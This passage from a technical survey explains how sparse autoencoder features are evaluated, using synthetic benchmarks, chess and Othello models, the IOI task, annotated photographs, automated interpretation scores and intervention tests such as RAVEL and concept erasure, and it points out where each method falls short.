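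They scored SAEs in two ways. The first pairs the dictionary's directions with the true ones and averages the cosine similarities, like the PW-MCC score but with the true features in place of a second dictionary. The second tests whether each latent fires when its closest true feature is present. It uses the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of a latent's activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches):

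F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest average F1, about 0.88 at the best L0, although they reconstructed poorly. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the true labels, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had not separated. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also caused more false alarms.

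Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, gave the best reconstructions. This is the step-by-step search in the calculation above, with the same weakness. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

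Similar patterns appear in language models, where Matryoshka SAEs score well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly, and SAE latents do worse than logistic regression probes. This is some evidence that the artificial data resemble real activations in relevant ways. But these patterns were already known when the artificial benchmark was built, and some of them rely on SAEBench scores, which may not measure how well an SAE recovers the true features.

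Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the same known features to check the benchmark scores themselves. He recreated several SAEBench tests on the artificial data and compared the scores of 35 SAEs with how well each had recovered the true features. One test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which every doctor is male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted concept are switched off. When the test switched off many latents, its scores were negatively correlated with true recovery, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin could not check tests that rely on written descriptions of latents, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

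### The assumption that features are directions

Both sets of artificial data assume the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that an activation is a sum of feature directions. Researchers dispute whether language models work this way. An SAE's success on such data doesn't show whether they do, because the data were built to fit the hypothesis.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs assume the linear representation hypothesis, so a design that fails when the hypothesis holds exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. Because the benchmark satisfies the hypothesis by construction, violations of it cannot explain SAE failures there, although they are often suggested as a possible reason for poor SAE results on language models.

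This reply works for failures. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go too far when they also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis. Their results show that current SAEs would have problems even if the hypothesis were true. Language models might also violate it, for example by representing some features along curved surfaces, which would give SAEs a second problem.

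The reply also holds only if the artificial case is easy in other respects, which is not obvious. One measure of difficulty is the interference between features. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so if L features of similar strength are present, the interference is roughly √(L/n) times the signal. This is 0.45 for 20 features in 100 dimensions, as in the data of Korznikov and colleagues, and 0.21 for 34 features in 768 dimensions, as in SynthSAEBench. For an SAE with 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.26 if the SAE's directions were random. By this measure, the 100-dimensional data are harder than a real model, so a method could fail on them and still work on Gemma.

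In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because they expect SAEs on language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. This shortage encourages hedging, so some of the failure was to be expected. They think a better SAE should solve this problem. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation would be realistic, and that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

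### Board games

Nobody designs the activations of a model trained on board games, but the state of the board is known exactly. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small language models that predict the next move in written records of chess and Othello games. The records list only the moves, but replaying them gives the position of every piece. The chess model, which was trained on 16 million human games, produces a legal move 99.8 per cent of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that linear probes can read the board from both models' activations.

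The answer key consisted of yes-or-no properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 properties for chess, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. To measure *coverage*, the researchers found the latent with the highest F1 score for each property and averaged these scores. To measure *board reconstruction*, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were right at least 95 per cent of the time when they indicated a property. They then predicted the boards in another 1,000 games, counting a property as present if any of its latents was active. The best results were:

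| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents are accurate but narrow. A latent that fires on a third of the positions with a knight on f3, and on no others, has an F1 of only 0.5, but several such latents can together cover all of those positions. Some latents might also track common arrangements of pieces. These latents would reveal what is on several squares at once without being detectors for any one of them.

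The board measures also showed differences that the usual scores missed. SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on them than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes looked equally good on sparsity and on how well the model still predicted when reconstructions replaced its activations.

These tests can show that an SAE has missed some of what the model represents about the board, since the probes recover more. A low coverage score is harder to interpret, because the answer key records facts about the board, not the model's features. The latents usually tracked properties relative to the player about to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The researchers avoided a mismatch by using only activations from just before White's moves. If they had mixed both players' turns and kept a list based on colour, a good latent for "my king" would have looked wrong half the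 time. There may be other mismatches that they did not know about. A high score shows that a latent matches a fact about the board, but not that the model uses it to choose moves.

### Features built from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, raise a similar concern about the board-game test: concepts that make sense to people may not match the model's computations. They instead used a task whose computation earlier research had already traced through the model. In this task, called *indirect object identification*, the language model GPT-2 Small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". According to the earlier research, the model detects the repeated name and its position, and uses both to exclude that name and copy the other one.

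Three attributes describe each prompt in this account: the name to be predicted (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). Makelov and colleagues gave every value of every attribute its own direction, at each of the relevant places in the model. The direction for "IO is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts in which Mary is the right answer, minus the average over all prompts. Adding the three directions for a prompt to the overall average ā gives an approximation of its activation:

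â = ā + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

To change the answer from Mary to Alice, the researchers subtract the Mary direction and add the Alice direction. The set of these directions, called a *supervised dictionary*, serves as the answer key. Because it is not ground truth by definition, they first had to show that it described the model well. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported that in more than 80 per cent of cases, these edits led to the same prediction as replacing the activations completely with those from the corresponding prompt.

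An SAE might divide the same information differently, for example with one latent for "Mary, mentioned first", another for "Mary, mentioned second", and none for Mary in general. For this reason, two of the three tests do not depend on what the latents mean.

In the first test, approximation, the researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the right name and the repeated one. This difference is normally about 3.3. If it falls to 2.97, the reconstructions score 0.9 for sufficiency. The researchers also remove the reconstruction, keeping only the overall average plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the SAE has captured the relevant information, the model should do as badly as when it receives the average alone.

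The test of control starts from two prompts that differ in one attribute. An algorithm chooses at most k latents to remove from the first prompt's activation or add from the second's, to bring the first activation as close as possible to the second. It can choose different latents for every prompt. The researchers then compare the model's answer after this edit with its answer after a complete swap. An SAE with separate latents for "Mary, first" and "Mary, second" can still do well, because exchanging one latent for another changes the name. The researchers also measure how much of the activation the edit replaced, since replacing all of it would always work.

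The interpretability test does assign meanings to latents, and a meaning can be a single attribute value, a combination such as a name in a particular position, or a group of names. The researchers give each latent the description with the highest F1 score, then repeat the edits using only latents whose descriptions fit the attribute they want to change. This checks whether a latent that seems to stand for Mary also affects the answer as its description implies.

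In the 2024 version, SAEs learned interpretable latents but were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. SAEs trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect, and did about as well as SAEs trained on the task with fixed random directions. In the 2025 version, TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, which separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task's own prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* attributes much of the improvement to a simple method for choosing which SAEs to edit with.

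This change shows that a negative result on one set of SAEs is weak evidence about the method in general. The positive result is narrow too, because researchers mostly want to use SAEs trained on general text, and these have far more features to separate than an SAE trained on thousands of nearly identical sentences.

The supervised dictionary also helped explain one SAE failure. At one place in the model, both names affected the answer by about the same amount, but the SAEs learned many latents for individual IO names and few for repeated names. The supervised directions for IO names were slightly longer than those for repeated names. As Makelov and colleagues subtracted more of the IO directions from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that affects the model's answer because another feature in the same place is slightly larger,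 and without labels this omission would have gone unnoticed.

A good score shows that a dictionary is useful for editing these attributes in this task, but not that the supervised directions, or the SAE's, are the units the model itself uses. Different sets of directions can support the same edits. Someone also has to work out the relevant attributes for every new task. *SAGE* (2024) saves some work by avoiding the need to train a separate SAE at each place in the model that matters for a task, and applies the approach to new tasks on models up to Gemma-2-2B.

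### Annotated photographs

For images, people can label the true features directly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used two collections of labelled photographs, CUB and COCO. CUB's annotators recorded the colours, shapes and patterns of birds, while COCO has labels for everyday objects. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the image representations of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2.

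Their matching procedure allows several latents to represent one concept. For example, one latent might fire on birds with bright red wings and another on birds with dark red wings. The procedure first picks the latent that best fits the label "red wings", sets aside the photographs it covers, and searches for a latent that fits the rest. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1 score, or after three latents in the main experiments. The concept counts as present if any of the chosen latents is active. This handles concepts that are split across latents, but not concepts that require two latents to be active together, such as a striped belly represented by "striped" and "belly". Larger dictionaries also produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

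This kind of match is only a correlation. A latent that fires on waves will match the label "surfboard" quite well, because most photographs of surfboards show the sea. To separate concepts that often appear together, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute. In the bird pairs, a plain breast might become spotted while the bird, its pose and the background stay the same. In the COCO pairs, one kind of object disappears. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by eye.

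They then measured whether the matched latents responded:

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

The score is Δadd − Δrem. Δadd is the average change in the activity of the latents for the added concept, where activity is 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise. Δrem is the same for the removed concept. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 60 per cent of pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 40 per cent, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1. The maximum is 2, or 1 for the COCO pairs, which only remove objects. A latent for waves would stay active after the surfboard disappeared, so it would add nothing to the score.

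The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matching improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four SAE types responded less well at the largest sizes, even though their matching scores held steady or improved. Across all the SAEs tested on COCO, the matching score barely predicted the response to edits, and the correlation was negative when each concept had only one latent. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, although the best size varied with the data and the type of SAE.

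This test can refute a label that looks right on ordinary photographs, which neither a list of a latent's strongest examples nor a probe can reliably do. Passing shows that a latent responds to the labelled change in the image, but not whether the vision model uses that information, because the researchers edited only the photographs and not the model's internal activity. An edit may also change something that annotators never recorded, such as the texture of the feathers, and a latent could be responding to that. Klotz and colleagues point out that errors in the annotations affect both scores, since the second depends on the matches made by the first. A latent that accurately tracks a property missing from the annotations gets no credit.

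## Testing the written description of a feature

No set of annotations covers everything that a language model's SAE latents might track, so researchers usually have one language model describe each latent in words and another test the description. This procedure is called *automated interpretation*.

### How a description gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version for SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens that activated it, marked the active tokens and their activation strengths,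 and asked Llama 3.1 70B for a short description. In their example, the excerpts include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the description covers prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

A second model, the scorer, then receives the description and some new excerpts, but not the latent's activity. It uses the description to predict the latent's activity on those excerpts, and the researchers compare its predictions with the recorded activity.

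In the original method, *simulation*, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Suppose a latent's actual strengths on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 1, because correlation ignores scale. A prediction of 0, 10, 10 and 0 scores 0.58. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of the descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

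Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat the description as a yes-or-no classifier, because an SAE latent is zero on nearly all texts and most of the variation in its value comes from whether it is active. In *detection*, the scorer judges whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, the scorer judges whether the tokens marked in an excerpt are the ones that activate it. A description that identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the latent can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

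Detection and fuzzing are both cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so by this standard the cheaper tests were little or no worse than simulation.

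### Rare latents and balanced tests

Paulo and colleagues scored each description on 100 excerpts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. This equal split is convenient but unrepresentative of ordinary text, where most latents are almost always inactive.

Suppose a description fits 90 per cent of the texts that activate a latent and 10 per cent of those that don't. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 0.90. In a million ordinary texts, of which 1,000 activate the latent, the description fits 900 of those 1,000 and 99,900 of the rest. Only 0.9 per cent of the 100,800 texts that fit the description activate the latent.

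Here the description predicts whether the latent activates, so its recall (the share of activating texts that fit the description) is 0.9 and its precision (the share of fitting texts that activate the latent) is 0.009.

For half of the texts that match the description to activate the latent, the description can match at most 0.09 per cent of non-activating texts. A sample of 100 non-activating texts is far too small to check this. A description that matches 3 per cent of all non-activating texts has about a 5 per cent chance of matching none in the sample, yet only 3 per cent of the texts it matches would activate the latent. The problem is worse for rarer latents, and Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a latent at less than 0.01 per cent.

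Larger samples would help, but the scorer also makes mistakes. If it misjudged one text in a hundred, even a perfect description would have a measured precision of about 9 per cent in this example. Low precision can therefore come from a vague description or an unreliable scorer. A balanced score is still useful for comparing descriptions, but it doesn't show that a text that fits the description will probably activate the latent.

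*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which scoring measures can detect descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. In one example, a neuron that responds to pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three pets, but its precision is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. Only a measure that accounts for both precision and recall will score "pet" above both of these descriptions.

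Two tests check whether a measure's score drops, as it should, when a correct concept's labels are altered. One removes half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels to make it too broad. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Recall on its own failed, as did AUC, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups.

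A balanced test can miss an overly broad description. If a description fits all 1,000 activating texts in the million and 1,000 of the others, its precision is 50 per cent and its F1 is 0.67. But it wrongly accepts only 0.1 per cent of the non-activating texts, so its expected score on a balanced test is above 0.999. Calculating F1 on the balanced sample would not help, because the sample would contain almost none of the texts that the description wrongly accepts.

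### The strongest examples

Simulation scores usually come from a mixture of the texts that activate a unit most strongly and texts drawn at random. This is why "stop" scores highly as a description of the "don't stop" unit. The strongest examples all contain "stop" and few of the random texts do, so the test hardly ever includes a text with "stop" but not "don't stop", which would expose the mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues found that even correlation, which passes their tests on unbiased samples, fails them when texts are sampled this way.

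Using only the strongest examples also affects the description. When Paulo and colleagues showed the describing model only these examples, its descriptions were concise and good at excluding texts that don't activate the feature, but they often failed to cover weaker activations. Examples from the full range of strengths led to broader descriptions, some too vague to be informative. A test that uses only the strongest examples would miss the failure to cover weaker activations.

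According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most existing evaluations, including many with human judges, check only whether an explanation matches a neuron's strongest inputs, which measures recall. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) instead treated each GPT-4 description of a neuron as a claim about all and only the texts that activate that neuron, and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions.

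If a text activates the latent but does not fit the description, the description may be too narrow, or the latent may respond to several unrelated things. If a text fits the description but does not activate the latent, the description may be too broad, or the latent may have gaps. For example, absorption can stop an "animal" latent from activating on dogs. These gaps do not show up in a list of activating examples, and it is hard to tell a bad description from a bad latent using a score that depends on the description.

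### Scoring a latent without describing it

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, assess latents without written descriptions. They count a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen some examples can tell activating texts from others, even if no one can put the pattern into words.

The test shows a judge five excerpts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in those four, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. The judge has to pick the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

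The two researchers took the test themselves for 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the other four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83.

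Across the latents, human success at finding intruders correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, both of which rely on descriptions. A language model's intruder scores correlated with the human ones at 0.75, no better than fuzzing, so the description step does not seem to distort fuzzing much, at least for ranking latents. The correlation for detection may be lower because detection does not mark particular tokens, while fuzzing and the intruder test do.

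In a variant of the test, all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different range of strengths. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, picked out one of the weakest examples among four of the strongest 51 per cent of the time. If the latents simply switched on for a single concept, it would have had to guess. So for many latents, the excerpts that activate them weakly differ from those that activate them strongly, and a description based on the strong ones will not cover both.

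Passing the intruder test shows that the activating texts have something in common, but not that the latent activates on every text that shares it. A latent that activated on a random half of all texts about dogs would pass easily. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by giving a language model 15 activating excerpts, with no description, and asking for 10 new texts of the same kind. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it.

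The researchers applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents they tested, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were good enough, they showed people 62 that had failed to activate the latent, without revealing where the texts came from. People judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that did activate it.

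The 6 per cent figure probably understates the problem. To make the test fair, Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare or that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed nearly 80 per cent of the sample. They also found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general.

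Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point to one cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs. They define the sensitivity of latent i with paraphrases:

Sᵢ = E[P(latent i is active on x′)], averaged over texts x that activate latent i

Here x′ is a random paraphrase of x. Suppose k = 2 and the three highest scores on a text are 3, 1.02 and 1, so the first two latents are active. If rewording lowers the second score to 0.99, the third latent replaces the second, even though the text's representation has barely changed.

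Such near ties become more common as k rises. In SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, while reconstruction improved. Dictionary width made little difference when k was fixed. The drop in sensitivity complicates the advice to avoid a low L0, because a setting that prevents latents from mixing features may make rare latents less dependable. However, some lost activations are correct, since a latent that tracks a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

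### Trying to refute a description

Random texts rarely include the cases where a description fails, so some researchers look for those cases deliberately. OpenAI reports in its summary that it improved scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, then revising the descriptions based on how the neurons responded. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tests published descriptions by generating texts to fit them. The website Neuronpedia described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it. The latent responded to material about the programming language Dart. Another latent was described as responding to third-person singular verbs, but its actual trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

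The errors in these descriptions are easy to correct. Mistakes are more serious when researchers believe a latent represents something abstract, such as reasoning. Researchers often look for such latents by comparing ordinary texts with texts in which a model works through a problem, then picking the latents whose activity differs most. But worked solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so this method would also pick a latent that detects only those phrases.

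Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* why sparsity might favour such phrases. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a strength of 2 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total length of 2, but it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.2 in each. With a sparsity penalty of λ = 1, the best value for each latent is the strength along its direction minus 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. The latent for "wait" is therefore 1.5, and the other 100 are zero.

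The example assumes that reasoning has no strong direction of its own, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Ma and colleagues use their analysis only to motivate their experiments. They used SAEs on several open models, including Google's Gemma 3 and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

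The researchers first looked for the words and short phrases that activated each latent most strongly, and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations, this noticeably raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the latents. The threshold was low, because a latent passed if any one of several ways of inserting the words had a small average effect. In the 14 combinations that the main results cover, 1,036 of 1,400 candidates passed, but only 614 (44 per cent of the candidates) showed a large effect. A response to inserted words also doesn't prove that a latent detects only those words, because it could respond to both "therefore" and the reasoning that usually accompanies it.

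The remaining 364 candidates were harder to explain by single words. Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them with the help of another model, Gemini 3 Pro. It received a latent's strongest words and examples and proposed a pattern that the latent might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, which counted if they raised the latent above half of its highest value on the reasoning texts;
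- paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the reasoning but avoided the pattern, which counted if the latent stayed below 5 per cent of that value.

The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had three of each. Gemini then used the evidence to classify the latent. It classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to the formal style of phrases like "We are given".

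These results are strong evidence that a difference between two collections of texts does not prove a latent is a reasoning feature, but weaker evidence that no SAE latent tracks reasoning. The search was designed to find failures, not to measure how common they are in ordinary use, and a persistent enough search might find exceptions even for a good latent. Running the same procedure on latents for simple concepts such as French would show how often that happens. The paraphrases are also weaker evidence than the false alarms, because many latents with accurate descriptions fail to respond to similar texts. Ma and colleagues add that a model might represent reasoning across many latents, which a test of individual latents would miss.

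### What a high score establishes

A high score on new texts shows that the latent's activity on those texts follows a pattern that words can convey. A low score is harder to interpret. OpenAI found that average scores rose with the ability of the describing model, and that GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity but poorly scoring descriptions, and most of these latents looked interpretable, so in those cases the fault was in the automated test.

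A high score does not show that a description is correct. For example, if a latent responds to the phrase "let's break this down", the description "reasoning" would predict its activity quite well if the test's activating texts were worked solutions and the others were ordinary web pages. The test can distinguish the two explanations only if it includes texts for which they predict different activity.

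The score also depends on how the test was run. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the latents fixed and varied the rest of the procedure. Detection scores for individual latents stayed fairly consistent when they changed the model that wrote the descriptions, but not when they drew a new random set of examples from the same texts. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so the problem mainly affects researchers who use a score to select particular latents. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording of the descriptions changed, although fuzzing had agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' work.

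A good description does not show that the latent is a real feature of the model. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that automated scores measure the quality of the explanation and cannot distinguish genuine features from spurious patterns. Even random features can score highly. A description of a unit's inputs also does not establish what the unit does in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or help count sentences. The description and its score would be the same in both cases.

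## Testing a feature by changing it inside the model

A latent can have an accurate description even if the network never uses the information it carries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. Both h₁ and h₃ match the input perfectly, so a probe would rate them equally. But the network multiplies h₁ by zero, so changing h₁ doesn't affect the output, while changing h₃ does. To find such differences in a real network, researchers use an *intervention*, which means editing the activation vector while the network processes an input and seeing how the output changes.

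### Ablation, amplification and swapping

Let e = x − x̂ be an SAE's reconstruction error for an activation vector x, and dᵢ the direction of latent i. Changing the latent's value from zᵢ to zᵢ′ and adding the error back gives

x′ = x̂ + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ + e = x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ

The common edits differ only in the new value:

- *Ablation* sets the latent to zero, so x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ.
- *Amplification*, the usual form of steering, multiplies the latent's value by some number m, so x′ = x + (m − 1)zᵢdᵢ, or fixes it at a chosen value α, so x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ. Fixing the value also works when the latent is inactive.
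- *Swapping* uses the value sᵢ that the latent takes on a second input, so x′ = x + (sᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Amplification shows whether a direction can produce an effect, and ablation shows whether the model depends on the latent for the input being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider ablation the stricter test of whether a few latents contain a whole concept. Amplifying one of ten latents for French might make a model write French, but removing the concept would require finding all ten. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information or other parts of the network may compensate.

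Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the reconstruction error when they edit a latent. In the earlier example, a French sentence about a dog had the activation (3, −1) and the reconstruction (2.5, −0.5), so the error is (0.5, −0.5). Ablating the French latent gives (0.5, −1) with the error and (0, −0.5) without it. Keeping the error leaves some French in the vector, while dropping it removes all the French but unintentionally halves the dog signal. A researcher who drops the error should therefore compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, because comparing it with the original activation would mix the effect of the edit with that of poor reconstruction.

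### RAVEL: changing one fact about Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses swapping to test whether a method can separate related facts, such as a city's country and its language. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities. Suppose some latents are thought to represent a city's country. While the model reads a prompt asking which country Paris is in, the researcher replaces these latents' values with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan". If the researcher makes the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

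The score has two parts. *Cause* is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to Tokyo's. *Iso*, for isolation, is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

An edit with a Cause of 0.7 and an Iso of 0.9 scores 0.8. If the model answers every prompt correctly before the edit, an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, because its Cause is 0 and its Iso is 1. An edit that turns every fact about Paris into the corresponding fact about Tokyo also scores 0.5, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0.

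On Meta's Llama 2 7B, SAE latents scored 48.6 per cent on entities not used to select them, which is no better than an edit with no effect would ideally score. The best method, which searched for directions using examples of both requirements, scored 60.1 per cent. The SAE was an early one, and a linear classifier selected its latents. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead train a mask to choose latents by how well swapping them satisfies both requirements. They drop the reconstruction error because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. The training doesn't use what the latents seem to mean, so a high score shows that some set of latents controls the country separately from other attributes, but not that the latents described as "country" do.

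Low scores can also reflect how the model stores the facts. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, which suggests that the model may not store them separately. The scoring also penalizes correct inferences when one fact implies another. If an edit moves Paris to Japan, the model loses points for also changing the continent to Asia, because Iso checks that every attribute other than country stays the same.

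### Removing a concept from a classifier

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced two tests based on ablation. *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with short professional biographies. The researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses, but in the training examples every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe learns to rely partly on gender. They then look for the latents that contribute most to a second probe, trained to predict gender. A latent's contribution is

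(d · P)(a₊ − a₋)

where d is the latent's direction, P contains the probe's weights, and a₊ and a₋ are the latent's average values on texts with and without the concept. A latent therefore ranks highly if the probe is sensitive to its direction and it is more active for one gender than the other.

The researchers set the top latents to zero (20 of them in SAEBench's main results) and test the profession probe on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

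SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

Here A is accuracy, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80 and A_ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.5.

*Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) does not need a biased dataset. The researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and attorney. For each class in turn, they ablate the latents that contribute most to it and measure the accuracy of all the probes. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. (The published formula has the opposite sign, which would give successful ablations a negative score.) If ablating each class's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.02, TPP is 0.23.

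Both tests take little compute because the probe is applied directly to the SAE's output and the rest of the language model never runs. For the same reason, they can't show that the language model uses particular latents to write about nurses or dentists. A good score means only that information about gender or dentistry is concentrated in a few latents, and that removing them does little harm to other information. Chanin's SCR results on artificial data are a reason for caution even about this narrower claim.

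### What a convincing intervention needs

The researcher should state the expected effect before making the edit. Otherwise, almost any change in the output can look like confirmation, particularly when the latent's description is vague. RAVEL meets this requirement because the correct answer after each swap is known in advance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the RAVEL data, expresses the prediction as a causal model in which the language model identifies the city and the attribute, then retrieves that attribute's value. If a method has found the right part of the network, swapping it should produce the other city's value.

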